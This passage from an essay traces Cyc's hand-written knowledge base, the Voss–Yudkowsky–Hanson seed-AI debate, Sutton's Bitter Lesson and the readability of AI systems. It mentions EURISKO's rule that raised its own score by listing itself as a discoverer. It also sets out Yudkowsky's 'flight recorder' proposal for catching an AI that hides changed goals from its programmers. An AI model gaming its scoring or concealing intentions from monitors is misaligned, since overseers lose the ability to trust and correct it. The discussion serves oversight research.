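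The third step has held up worst. Lenat wrote in 1995 that statistics about which words occur together could not settle who "they" are. Language models trained on text now do this routinely, without a hand-written knowledge base. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, want a successor to Cyc but acknowledge great progress on many of the tasks Lenat intended Cyc for, including translation and speech understanding. The second step may still be true, but a network could learn simple patterns first and harder ones on top of them. It would then supply its own first body of knowledge, so it doesn't follow that people must write it.

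### What there was to write

The original plan was to work through a one-volume encyclopedia. In an earlier paper, *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) counted about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day, encoding them would take about 150 person-years. The writers would encode what an article stated and then what its author had assumed every reader knew. An article about coke, the fuel made from coal, didn't explain why anyone would make it, so the writers had to add that people run an industrial process when its products are worth more than its inputs.

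They also worked on a pair of sentences from McCarthy: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. To derive that from written statements, a program needs at least these:

- People react to an event only if they are aware of it.
- To be aware of an event, a person must be alive and must witness it or hear about it.
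- A person lives for one continuous stretch of time.
- News about famous people travels widely, and is especially likely to reach their rivals.
- Napoleon and Wellington were famous rivals.

Lenat and colleagues then asked why the news would travel, and drew a tree of human goals that included curiosity and the wish to seem important. As with MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, each explanation depended on another. They expected the work to taper off because the deeper explanations would matter only in unusual cases. In the fall of 1985 an average article still required dozens of new common-sense entries, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles. Lenat's 1995 account doesn't show whether that happened, because he measured progress in assertions instead of articles.

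### One assertion, symbol by symbol

Cyc's statements are in a formal language called CycL. This one comes from Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues, in *Knowledge Begets Knowledge* (2005), a paper from Cycorp, the company that Lenat formed to continue the project:

*(relationAllExists ingredients Croissant Flour)*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| | The parentheses enclose one statement, and the first symbol inside gives its form |
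| relationAllExists | Everything in the first class has the named relation to something in the second class |
| ingredients | The relation between a thing and what it is made from |
| Croissant | The class of all croissants |
| Flour | The class of all portions of flour |

In English, every croissant has some flour in it. The first symbol is shorthand, which Cyc expands into an ordinary rule:

*(implies (isa ?X Croissant) (ingredients ?X Flour))*

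Here *?X* stands for anything, as *x* did in the statements about Tux, and *isa* means "is a member of the class". The shorthand spares people from writing variables, which are easy to get wrong. Another example in the same paper, about cafés selling coffee, expands into a rule that declares that some *?X* exists but never uses it. The mistake is harmless, and anyone who knows the notation can spot it.

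General statements like these also let Cyc reject some bad entries. If somebody typed in that Michael Witbrock is a piece of lawn furniture, the check would go as follows:

1. Witbrock is a person, and every person is an animal.
2. Every piece of lawn furniture is a manufactured product.
3. *(disjointWith Animal ManufacturedProduct)* means that nothing is both an animal and a manufactured product.
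4. The new entry contradicts these statements, so Cyc refuses it.

Witbrock and colleagues add in a footnote that the third statement may not be true forever.

### Separate contexts and statements that hold by default

People can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts. That is true at a party but false during heart surgery or in a dark room. Lenat's team first tried to put all of Cyc's assertions into one common pool, removing their dependence on context as far as possible. Later they tagged each assertion with the contexts in which it holds. A microtheory is a set of assertions that share such a context, and Cyc had several for different ways of thinking about time. To carry an assertion about noses into another context, Cyc also has to carry over any assumptions that the new context doesn't share, such as the assumption that there is enough light to see.

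Only the assertions within a context have to agree with each other, so one context can include vampires without creating a contradiction in other contexts.

Most of Cyc's assertions are true only by default. Early versions attached a number to each one, much like MYCIN's certainty factors. Lenat describes how rule writers end up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule slightly stronger than another. Dozens of people doing this to hundreds of thousands of rules can't keep the numbers consistent. His team replaced most of them with statements such as "assertion A is less likely than assertion B", and had the engine collect arguments on both sides and compare them. If the Tux knowledge base worked this way, the engine would find an argument that Tux flies and another that he doesn't. Someone could rank the rule about penguins above the rule about birds to settle the matter.

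Contexts also gave writers more to keep track of. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, who studied the version of Cyc that Cycorp gave to researchers, reported in 2010 that a trained specialist could easily spend several minutes choosing the right microtheory for a new piece of knowledge.

### More than 700 reasoners

CycL can express statements about what one country believes another wants, which are awkward or impossible to state in simpler formal languages. This expressiveness makes reasoning slow, because a general-purpose engine has far too many possible steps to try. Lenat's team gave up completeness, the guarantee that the engine will eventually derive everything that follows from the knowledge base.

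Cyc's developers also wrote special-purpose reasoners, each for a type of subproblem that came up often. By mid-2004 Cyc had over 700. A reasoner that handles only classes, for instance, can work out that a croissant is a food by following links from each class to the broader ones, without considering any other kind of rule. Lenat later reported that the most general reasoner was so slow that the whole system ran faster without it, and that Cycorp had turned it off by 2010.

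When Cyc produces no answer, an engineer has no trace to follow and can't tell from the statements alone whether knowledge is missing or the reasoners stopped too early.

### Forty years of figures

The fullest independent account is Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history from 2025. The table lists Liu's totals beside figures from Lenat and Cycorp.

| Date | Assertions | Terms | Effort and cost | Source |
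|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About 1 million written by hand | About 100,000 | About 100 person-years | Lenat |
| Mid-2004 | More than 2.2 million | More than 250,000 | Not given | Witbrock and colleagues |
| 2025 | About 30 million | Not given | About 2,000 person-years and $200 million | Liu |

The rows are broadly consistent, but a summary of Liu's history calls the 30 million items "rules", while Cycorp's count of assertions includes both facts and rules, and facts are much easier to collect. Neither Cycorp paper gives a cost in dollars, so the papers can't confirm the $200 million figure.

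If a larger knowledge base made adding to it easier, as Lenat expected, output per person should have climbed steeply. The 1995 figures work out to about 10,000 assertions per person-year. Liu's totals for the whole project work out to about 15,000, at a little under $7 per assertion. In the nine years after 1995, when the program was supposed to begin learning on its own, the number of assertions only a little more than doubled.

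Counting assertions is a crude test, as Lenat pointed out. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and he could have entered a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons". Instead, the writers entered one general statement that occupations rarely overlap unless one is a specialization of the other. Total effort also includes the people who wrote reasoners and did work for customers. Even so, these numbers show no sign that the knowledge already entered made it faster to add more.

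Cyc did find uses. In 1995 Lenat had a prototype that searched personnel records for violations of common sense, such as employees hired before they were born. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a company called Lucid was selling systems built on Cyc. One helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies and gave the reasons for choosing each one. Another flagged a possible case of insider trading because an organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and people who sit next to each other usually know each other. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* also lists the CIA and Goldman Sachs as clients, and cites Guha's view that techniques rooted in Cyc have affected most people's lives.

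An ordinary expert system could also contain a rule about people who sit together, but the case for Cyc is that it already had one. Lenat said in 2019 that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were in the knowledge base before the project began. This is the best evidence that hand-written common sense was reusable, although Lenat had more reason than anyone to believe that it was.

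### Whether Cyc came to learn by itself

In 1995 Lenat had "very high" hopes for learning and language understanding over the next ten years. In 2005 Witbrock and colleagues wrote that Cyc would need substantially more knowledge and cheaper ways of getting it. They had built several tools that used the existing knowledge base to help add to it.

Collecting simple facts went well. People with light training used forms to enter half a million assertions about terrorist attacks, averaging 96 an hour. Another tool searched web pages for likely completions of statements such as "cafés sell ...", and reviewers only had to accept or reject them. In an hour they reviewed 609 suggestions and marked 414 as true.

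Rules were much harder. Subject experts without training in logic tended to confuse a class with a single member of it, even in a plain sentence like "croissants contain flour". Tools for getting rules from these experts were slow and mostly ineffective. Witbrock and colleagues suspected that people don't think about their own reasoning in anything like the form a logical engine needs. This fits Clancey's experience with physicians who could not explain the rules they followed.

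So they had a program look for rules instead, by searching the facts in Cyc for regularities involving ten relations. It proposed about 300 rules. In an early trial, reviewers judged 7.5% correct as written and another 35% correct apart from minor edits. This was a kind of learning, and it depended on the hand-written knowledge base, as Lenat had argued it would. But more than half the proposals were no good, and a person had to read every one.

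Stephen Reed, who had worked at Cycorp for seven years, later gave a blunter assessment of the tools for experts. He had been the company's first manager on a military research program to let experts enter knowledge directly. In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson, who defended Cyc against Yudkowsky, asked a mailing list for recent critiques of it, and Reed replied. Reed (2008), in *Seeking CYC critiques*, wrote that the work had satisfied the military sponsor, but that the tools "never lived up to Cycorp's expectations" because subject experts still could not extend the knowledge base quickly without help from Cycorp's own specialists.

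That had not changed much by 2016. Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc and said that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge, but Lucid still interviewed experts for each new customer and entered what they said. In 2023 people at Cycorp still checked every new assertion by hand for accuracy, generality and the right context. Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that there is no evidence it ever became generally intelligent. That seems fair by the standard Lenat set in 1985 and 1995, when writing by hand was supposed to be the first stage.

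### Seventy pages of chemistry

Cyc's scope makes it hard to tell what any part of it cost or how well it worked. Project Halo set a smaller task that ended with an exam. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid three teams, from Cycorp, SRI International and the German company Ontoprise, to encode about 70 pages of chemistry at the level of an American Advanced Placement course. Their systems then had to answer new questions and justify each answer in a form people could read.

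Friedland and colleagues reported in 2004 that all three systems performed about as well as the median human candidate. Writing knowledge by hand had worked in a subject whose textbooks already set out most of the rules, but it was expensive. Allen gave Cycorp about $700,000 for its part, or about $10,000 a page. At that rate, a thousand-page textbook would cost $10 million.

Cycorp's system did worst. Reed says this was because it took too long to run and the graders found its justifications too complex. The other teams had written special modules for solving chemistry problems, while Cycorp used its general engine and extended it for chemical equations where necessary. Reed considered Cycorp's approach more principled, though he may have been biased as a former employee. The common sense that Cycorp had spent years adding to Cyc gave it no visible advantage on the chemistry exam.

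### Writing was slow, but reading was faster

Most of this record concerns the effort of writing rules, but in the trial with machine-proposed rules, Witbrock and colleagues also timed the reviewers. One reviewer could judge about 20 rules an hour, while human experts in earlier experiments had written about three. Even after throwing out more than half the proposals, a reviewer would have found eight or nine an hour that were correct or nearly so, though the time needed to edit them would reduce the gain. The slow part of the old method was getting people to put their knowledge into rules. Having a program generate the rules avoids that step, and people can still read them.

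However, reviewers found rules hard to understand in the abstract, and they asked to see a concrete example whenever the tool offered one. Witbrock and colleagues thought that amateurs might never review rules well. Lenat had run into a stranger version of the problem with EURISKO. One of the first rules it invented soon had nearly the highest possible score, but Lenat couldn't see what was so good about it when he examined it, even though he had designed the format it was written in. He had to watch it run to discover that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised its score.

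In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) defend Cyc largely on the grounds that people can read it. Gary Marcus is a psychologist and longtime critic of relying on neural networks alone. He and Lenat set out 16 requirements for a trustworthy AI and argue that language models produce answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct. A system like Cyc can show every step of its reasoning, and people can trace each statement it used back to its origin. Lenat and Marcus think this makes even long arguments "both trustworthy and interpretable".

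The part about origins is persuasive, since MYCIN had old rules that nobody could explain. The claim about long arguments is harder to accept after Project Halo, where Cycorp lost marks because its arguments were too complex for the graders, even though they could see every step.

None of these benefits depends on who wrote the statements. A rule found by a program would be just as easy to trace if it came with a record of the data behind it. Lenat and Marcus themselves propose joining the two kinds of system, and they thought the chatbots of 2023 were often better than Cyc at understanding ordinary language. Cyc couldn't learn by reading because it lacked that ability. Lenat had expected hand-written common sense to provide it, but in this plan a neural network trained on text would do so.

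### A proposal for a shared successor

In 2025 more than 50 researchers met at a workshop of the main American AI conference, AAAI, to discuss what a new Cyc might look like. In the resulting paper, Chaudhri and colleagues, including Witbrock, propose a "knowledge resource", which they define as curated knowledge "that can be examined and verified by humans". The definition covers logical rules, ontologies, models of cause and effect, and even ordinary English if it is unambiguous enough.

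The proposed resource is meant to avoid several of Cyc's problems. Cycorp kept most of its knowledge base private, and the free version, OpenCyc, contained only a small fraction of it, so outsiders had little to build on. The new resource would consist of open modules that an engineer could install as easily as a software library. Each piece of knowledge would come with its source and the context in which it applies. Contributors would agree on shared conventions instead of arguing about the ideal notation.

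Chaudhri and colleagues think such modules are most justified where the rules already exist and errors have serious consequences, as in calculating income tax. They also mention fact-checking systems and robots, whose builders currently write everyday knowledge from scratch for each project. Their example of basic arithmetic, at which they say people easily beat chatbots, is weaker because a language model can use a calculator, though the calculator follows rules that people wrote.

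It is less clear who would do the writing. The paper attributes some of the best earlier work to a few "ontological prodigies" and proposes replacing them with a community that follows repeatable methods. Contributors would draft rough statements covering a whole subject and then refine them in stages. Even with tools, training and paid staff, Cycorp found that experts needed help from specialists, so volunteers would probably struggle with anything beyond simple facts. Language models might write the first drafts for people to review, which is faster than writing them. Chaudhri and colleagues mention that possibility but call it under-explored.

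## The seed-AI argument against hand-written knowledge

Lenat wanted people to write down common sense so that a machine would know enough to start learning. In 2002, two chapters intended for the same book proposed building the learner first and letting it acquire common sense itself. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) described a prototype that his company, Adaptive A.I., was building this way. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* set out Yudkowsky's ideas for a seed AI. Voss's main concern was wasted work, while Yudkowsky's was what hand-written knowledge leaves out.

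### Voss's case against loaded databases

Voss defined general intelligence as the set of skills that lets something learn anything, at least in principle. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system is generally intelligent because it can acquire and improve knowledge, however much or little it already has.
2. A system with that ability can acquire most of what people would otherwise type in.
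3. It can also update its knowledge as the world changes, whereas people have to maintain a loaded database.
4. Engineers can build such a system with existing technology.
5. So much of the effort that goes into huge databases of knowledge is wasted.

Voss expected the system to improve in two phases. Programmers would first code the basic skills it needed to learn a large amount about the world. Later, it would understand its own design well enough to improve it as well. The prototype had no database of facts and stored everything it learned in a single network of patterns. Voss planned to try it in simple simulated worlds without programming it for the particular task. In one test, it would watch over a building and learn what a normal scene looked like. In another, it would learn to name at least a hundred objects.

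Voss and Lenat disagreed about the second step. Lenat held that a program that knows little can learn little, while Voss thought a few well-chosen abilities would be enough. Voss offered human intelligence as proof that a general learner can pick up any specialized skill. But people are born with a great deal that evolution supplied, so the human example shows that a general learner is possible, but not how much it needs at the start.

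The conclusion is also too strong. Even if a general learner would eventually make a database redundant, people can use the database until then. Clinicians used SNOMED CT for years while researchers were still looking for a general learner.

Voss also objected that hand-written facts lack grounding. He thought concepts get their meaning from patterns that a system senses for itself, so facts about cats and dogs that people typed into Cyc, however accurate, would mean nothing to a computer that had never encountered an animal.

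### An adder and a table of sums

Yudkowsky made a related complaint using addition. Imagine researchers who want a computer to add but don't know how a processor does it. They build a knowledge base of sums instead, with one entry for 2 + 2 = 4, another for 21 + 16 = 37, and one for every other pair of numbers. A 32-bit number can have 2³² different values, so a complete table for adding two of them needs

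*2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴*

entries, or about 18 billion billion. Storing just the answers, at four bytes each, would take about 74 billion gigabytes.

A real processor stores none of these sums. It treats each number as a row of bits and can add them a column at a time from the right, as a child does on paper. In each column there are three bits to add: one from each number and one carried from the column before. The answer bit is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. The circuit carries a 1 to the next column if at least two of them are 1. This is how it adds 21 and 16:

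| | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carried in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The answer is 32 + 4 + 1, or 37. A simple circuit for one column has five logic gates, so 32 columns take 160 gates.

In Yudkowsky's story, the researchers who don't know about this circuit run into the same troubles as AI researchers. They start internet projects to collect addition facts from volunteers, they argue about how the token "thirty-seven" gets its meaning, and the optimists blame past failures on slow computers. He thought many real difficulties with common sense arose in a similar way, because researchers were trying to list high-level facts that people work out from something lower-level.

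He admitted that the analogy was partly unfair. Even if the story is right about addition, it doesn't prove that the same mistake caused real AI projects to struggle. He also thought a table of sums would be easier to rescue than a semantic network, because someone could work out the rules of arithmetic from its entries.

The analogy is unfair in another way too. Nobody has to write addition as a table. Two statements cover all the whole numbers:

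*x + 0 = x*

*x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1*

People can write general statements by hand and read them easily. Cyc's writers preferred one general statement about occupations to a million particular ones. The analogy in the seed-AI argument counts against storing every instance, which good knowledge engineers already avoided where they could.

Engineers designed the adder, and they can read it, test it and prove it correct. The analogy is a good argument for finding the right mechanism, but it gives no reason to prefer one that a machine has learned or one that people can't read.

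### What a hand-written concept leaves out

Yudkowsky's reason for wanting learned content was that most concepts, unlike numbers, have a lower level that nobody knows how to write down. He divided a mind into five levels:

- Code, or nerve cells in a person.
- Sensory modalities, such as vision, which he thought programmers could build directly.
- Concepts, which the system forms from experience and keeps.
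- Thoughts, which combine concepts, as a sentence does.
- Deliberation, the sequences of thoughts that people use to explain, predict and plan.

A semantic network represents a concept such as "light bulb" as a single token, without sensory information. To suggest what this leaves out, Yudkowsky asked his readers to picture a triangular light bulb. In less than a second, he pictured a glass pyramid with smooth edges. Along the way, he briefly noticed that a triangle is flat but a bulb isn't, and that a glass pyramid would have edges sharp enough to cut someone. A link between the tokens "triangular" and "light bulb" would not resolve either conflict. He meant this as an illustration, not as evidence, because people are poor at observing their own thinking.

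He gave a similar account of facts about journeys, such as that a trip from A to B followed by one from B to C takes the traveler from A to C. A system that can picture a route doesn't need to store this fact, because it can get it from the picture. McCarthy's premise that "at" is transitive was a similar statement. A picture would also have avoided the fault Bar-Hillel found in that premise, because it would show how far apart things are.

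Reasoning with mental pictures makes the engineer's job harder, though. Bar-Hillel could object to McCarthy's premise because it was written down. If a system works out its conclusions from mental pictures, there may be no statement to object to. The engineer then has to examine the program that draws the pictures, which is manageable if people wrote it.

Yudkowsky didn't expect people to write everything else the same way. The human visual system evolved to handle edges, shading and motion, but it has no built-in knowledge of butterflies. People learn about butterflies by seeing them. The concept they form stays connected to their memories of particular butterflies and to other concepts such as fluttering, and they can use it to imagine a blue butterfly. A programmer who tried to build all this by hand would probably lose patience and leave most of it out.

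Yudkowsky saw two more problems with content that programmers supply. He called the first "opacity," the risk that the AI's own subsystems could not modify the content. The second was "isolation," which meant that the AI would lack what it would have needed to learn before reaching that knowledge by itself. MYCIN's tetracycline rule illustrates isolation, because the program had the physicians' conclusion but none of what they had learned about teeth and bones. He still allowed programmers to supply a few starter concepts, if they made them with versions of the AI's own tools and the AI replaced them as early as possible.

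Later language models partly support this account. They turn each word into a long list of numbers that interact with those of the words around it, a much richer representation than a bare token. But models trained only on text could still say sensible things about unfamiliar combinations of concepts, so a system seems to need less sensory experience than Yudkowsky and Voss thought.

### People may still need to read what they did not write

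If these arguments work, people don't need to write a system's content. It doesn't follow that they have no need to read it. Voss wanted to do away with coded knowledge, but he still wanted a system that engineers could understand. One of his objections to evolving AI programs through random variation and selection was that the results are generally opaque, because the process selects for performance and not for comprehensibility. He asked for the following features:

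| What Voss wanted | What it would expose | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible documentation | The design | Engineers |
| Debugging aids | The design as it runs | Engineers |
| A way to retrace thoughts and decisions | The steps behind a decision | Not specified |
| Labels on patterns and the links between them | Some of the content | Not specified |
| Access to all internal data as input | The content | The system itself |
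| Available design specifications | The design | Engineers and the system |

Voss gave engineers good access to the design, but was vaguer about their access to the content. His network stored each concept as a range of values along many dimensions, and an engineer could not tell from a concept's label where those ranges began and ended. The network also stored well over a million features, too many for anyone to survey.

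Voss's closest rival was Novamente, a project led by Ben Goertzel that combined a network with explicit logical relations. Voss granted that this made its internal state fairly easy to understand, compared with a pure network. He rejected the design anyway, because he thought its designers had built in meanings that the system had not learned from experience, and that this would make it brittle. He also complained that the field had a "false dichotomy" between explicit symbols and incomprehensible patterns. He may have been right, but the labels and retraceable decisions on his list don't provide a way to read the patterns.

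### A flight recorder for an AI's thoughts

Voss's system would have full access to its own data, so perhaps it could read its store and answer whatever engineers asked. This would help with ordinary faults, because the system could search its knowledge for contradictions far faster than a person could, and engineers could check the few it found.

The trouble comes when the system itself may not be trustworthy. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, considered an AI whose goals have gone wrong and that is clever enough to realize its programmers would object. It would probably pretend that nothing had changed. As a safeguard he described a "flight recorder", which would work like this:

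1. The AI runs on hardware that always does exactly the same thing when given the same inputs.
2. The recorder stores every input, including every change to the code, with its exact time. Neither the AI nor the staff can alter the recording.
3. By replaying the inputs, programmers can reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment.
4. They search those states for the moment when the AI decided to hide something.

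The programmers could search for as long as they needed, so the AI would have to hide its intentions from every tool that people might invent later, as well as from existing ones. People would have to build those tools without the AI's help because, Yudkowsky argued, no tool the AI had touched could be fully trusted. For the same reason, people can't rely on the AI's own account of what it has stored.

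Yudkowsky expected much of that store to be hard to read. He listed concepts, memories and neural networks among the "non-human-readable material" that one AI might pass to another. The recorder would preserve this material without making it clearer, so understanding it would depend on the tools. Replaying the AI's whole history would also take as much computing power as the AI had used in its lifetime. Yudkowsky thought the recorder would reduce people's anxiety more than it reduced the actual risk.

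His less demanding alternative was a subsystem that summarized the AI's thoughts in human-readable form and wrote the summaries to a tamper-proof log. The AI would help build this subsystem while the AI's goals were still good. The log would work only if an intention to hide something was visible in the summaries, a person reading them would recognize it, and the subsystem recorded it before the AI could act on it.

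Yudkowsky asked for all this even though he wanted an AI to learn its morals as well as its facts. He thought endless lists of prohibitions were the wrong approach, because programmers would certainly make mistakes and the AI needed to be able to correct them. A mistake in what it had been taught would be a small risk as long as it wanted to learn what was right. But letting an AI learn its morals makes checking more important, because the programmers can't consult a list they wrote and have to find out what the AI has concluded.

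### The rejected mortgage applicant

Engineers also need to be able to read systems that aren't deceptive. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a bank that uses a machine-learning program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the program isn't given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for Black applicants has been falling, and in a test with ten apparently equally qualified applicants, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the Black ones.

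If the program is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why it judges applicants as it does. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network, an auditor might discover that it uses applicants' addresses and marks people down for being born in, or having lived in, mostly poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that AI that takes over social functions should be "transparent to inspection" as well as powerful.

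In this example, people detect the discrimination by comparing the program's decisions, without reading the program. Reading the program helps them find the cause, so that the bank can fix it and a court can judge it.

Both readable methods in the example learn from data, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky weren't asking the bank to go back to hand-written rules. Yudkowsky could consistently argue against hand-written knowledge in 2002 and for readable systems later, because whether people write a system's knowledge is a separate question from whether they can read it. But he could not assume that the most capable learners would also be readable.

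### Hanson's reply about content

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson shared a blog, where they argued about how AI would develop. In *Disappointment in the Future*, Yudkowsky reviewed old forecasts by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Hanson commented that scoring forecasts properly requires a probability for each one and someone else's forecasts for comparison. Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on probabilities for the future of Cyc, but they did make rival forecasts.

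Yudkowsky called EURISKO perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and said that Lenat then wasted his life on Cyc. In a post called "I Heart Cyc", published on December 1, 2008, Hanson replied that anyone who thought so highly of EURISKO should take seriously Lenat's own conclusion from it, that AI systems needed more knowledge. He accepted that Cyc might have made poor choices about format or what to encode first, but said that no other source matched its size, scope and integration. If knowledge was as important as Lenat thought, Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's, translating it into whatever format they used.

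Yudkowsky answered that Cyc consisted almost entirely of "fake knowledge". He again applied the renaming test, which replaces all the names in a program with random strings. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would play just as well. Cyc might still be able to count, he thought, but would know nothing about the real world. He added that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, although a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc.

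Hanson made a good objection to the test. If someone replaced every word that a person spoke or heard with a random string, the person could no longer hold a conversation, because conversation depends on shared names. This would not show that the person had known nothing before. Yudkowsky still had a point, because a person who lost all their words could find the kitchen and make a sandwich, and Cyc had no abilities of that kind.

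Five days later, in a post called "Shared AI Wins", Hanson argued more generally that AI "just won't happen without a whole lot of content", and that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He said that AI, like cells and economies, needs both a good structure and an enormous number of correct details.

Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data. Hanson said it does, but that it also inherits a lot of information about which patterns to expect, and that its parents then direct its attention and tell it things. By "content" he meant anything inside the architecture that helps a system focus its attention well, not just facts about capital cities. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need some of this at the start, such as rules of probability and *modus ponens*, though less than a baby has. Hanson thought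 those rules would not get it very far, and that it would also have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

By this point the two were closer than their exchange about Cyc suggests. They agreed that a learner needs something built in, but disagreed about how much it needs and how far it could get without the knowledge people had already worked out.

### How the forecasts turned out

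By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. Evidence since then has counted against Cyc more strongly than he conceded, but it has supported some of his other claims.

| Forecast | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI projects will import Cyc's knowledge | Hanson | The leading systems did not need it |
| Machines will be able to use Cyc well before they can use ordinary human writing | Hanson | Language models learned from ordinary writing |
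| An AI will need a large share of what people already know | Hanson | Language models got it from text, but a Go program managed without it |
| Good algorithms will matter more than computing power | Yudkowsky | Researchers made most of their progress with far more computing power |
| Language should wait until machines have the abilities of an animal | Voss | Language models came first |
| A general learner will keep its own knowledge up to date | Voss | A language model's weights normally stay fixed until its developers train it again |

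A 2023 review of the debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, judges Yudkowsky clearly right about Cyc but finds the broader question of human content hard to decide. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level in days, entirely from games against itself. Yudkowsky took this as support for his position because the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence because he had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly without much content.

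Go is an unusually favorable case because its rules are simple and complete, so a program can generate any number of games and always determine who won. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game in which each player sees only part of the map, began by imitating human games. The review also says this of OpenAI's Dota 2 player, but that program learned by playing against itself.

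Language models are more relevant because they are far more general. Their developers trained them to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of which nobody had prepared for a machine. That is much closer to feeding data into an architecture than Hanson thought possible, and no one had to encode the knowledge in logic. But people had written the text, which contained explanations, arguments and instructions, so the models did inherit a lot of human content. The review points out that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model lists 18 people for work on the data, more than for the architecture. Later models also learn by practicing on problems whose answers a program can check, but they generally start with what they learned from text.

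Hanson was right that the machine would need what people knew. Voss and Yudkowsky were right that people didn't have to write that knowledge for the machine, because people had already written most of it for one another. Lenat's project fits neither conclusion.

Computing power is the clearest point against Yudkowsky. In 2008 he guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, and perhaps on one from 1996. A commenter on the review calculated that between 2012 and 2020 algorithms became 44 times more efficient, while the total computing power used in a large training run grew by a factor of more than 10,000. Other commenters disputed how to measure the improvement in algorithms, and argued that those large runs would have achieved little without new ideas.

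Hanson had also predicted that AI designs would converge, making content easier to share. Yudkowsky thought that two AI systems would have learned to think in what amounted to different languages. Most systems did converge on the transformer, and researchers can sometimes combine what two networks have learned by averaging their weights, if the networks started out the same and shared their early training. Some commenters thought the review was too generous to Hanson here, because developers still trained most new models from scratch. Cyc's supporters had expected knowledge to be easy to share because it was in an explicit, common format, but people now download and reuse weights that nobody can read.

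### The Bitter Lesson

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that this kind of result was typical of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first and which they find satisfying. Then progress slows, and eventually a more general method that uses much more computing power overtakes the program.

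Sutton gave four main examples. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned what to look for did better than programs written to look for edges and simple shapes. He concluded that people should build in methods for finding knowledge rather than the knowledge they had already found.

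Sutton's lesson supports Voss and Yudkowsky against Lenat, but it also counts against their own plans, because it applies to hand-made design as well as hand-made facts. Yudkowsky thought programmers could write the visual system, but vision is one of the places where learning beat what programmers wrote. Voss wanted to engineer each basic ability explicitly.

The lesson is not absolute. Deep Blue searched an enormous number of positions, but it scored them with rules people wrote and tuned. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that image-recognition networks work partly because engineers built in the idea that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. People still contribute this kind of knowledge, but in small amounts and at a very general level.

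Sutton also compared programs only by their performance, such as how well they played games or recognized speech. He did not consider how easily an engineer could find out why a program had made a mistake. A bank could accept everything in his essay and still need to explain its decisions to a court.

The difference between writing and reading is especially clear in a language model, because its developers train it on readable text but end up with weights that nobody can read. They can't use the text as a readable version of the model. Deleting a false sentence from the training text doesn't change the finished model, and even a retrained model might make the same claim, having learned it from many other pages. The text fails the condition about causation, much like a file of loan rules that a bank no longer uses, and it is far too long to survey.

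### Grown and not understood

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes recent progress in AI to finding ways to "grow" systems without a deeper understanding of intelligence. Yudkowsky had earlier described progress as the building of a carefully designed seed. The supplement contrasts grown systems with Deep Blue, whose code people wrote by hand, so an engineer can look at any part of it and see what it does and how it relates to the rest. Knowing a language model's architecture tells an engineer almost nothing about what its individual weights do. The same behavior might come from machinery in a thousand different places in the network, and there may be no short and complete description of how it works.

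Yudkowsky and Soares still think that intelligence is understandable in principle. They compare it to fire, which people understand and know how to control, even though nobody can predict which fragment of a log will become the first ember to float away. They think it would be an extremely bad idea to scale up something like ChatGPT to superintelligence before people understand AI that well.

In an earlier paper from Yudkowsky's institute, *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010), Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár were mildly hopeful that such an understanding would come. They asked whether efficient general intelligence follows from a few simple principles or is a collection of special tricks. If the principles are simple, people might be able to design an AI transparent enough to be demonstrably safe. They thought the evidence weakly favored simple principles. Brain size correlates with intelligence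 both within and across species, which suggests that evolution could sometimes get more intelligence by adding more of the same. Complex learning also evolved separately in crows, elephants, primates, and octopuses and their relatives. And a hundred lines of Python are enough to write a program that eventually predicts any source of data as well as any other program could, though it needs infinite computing power.

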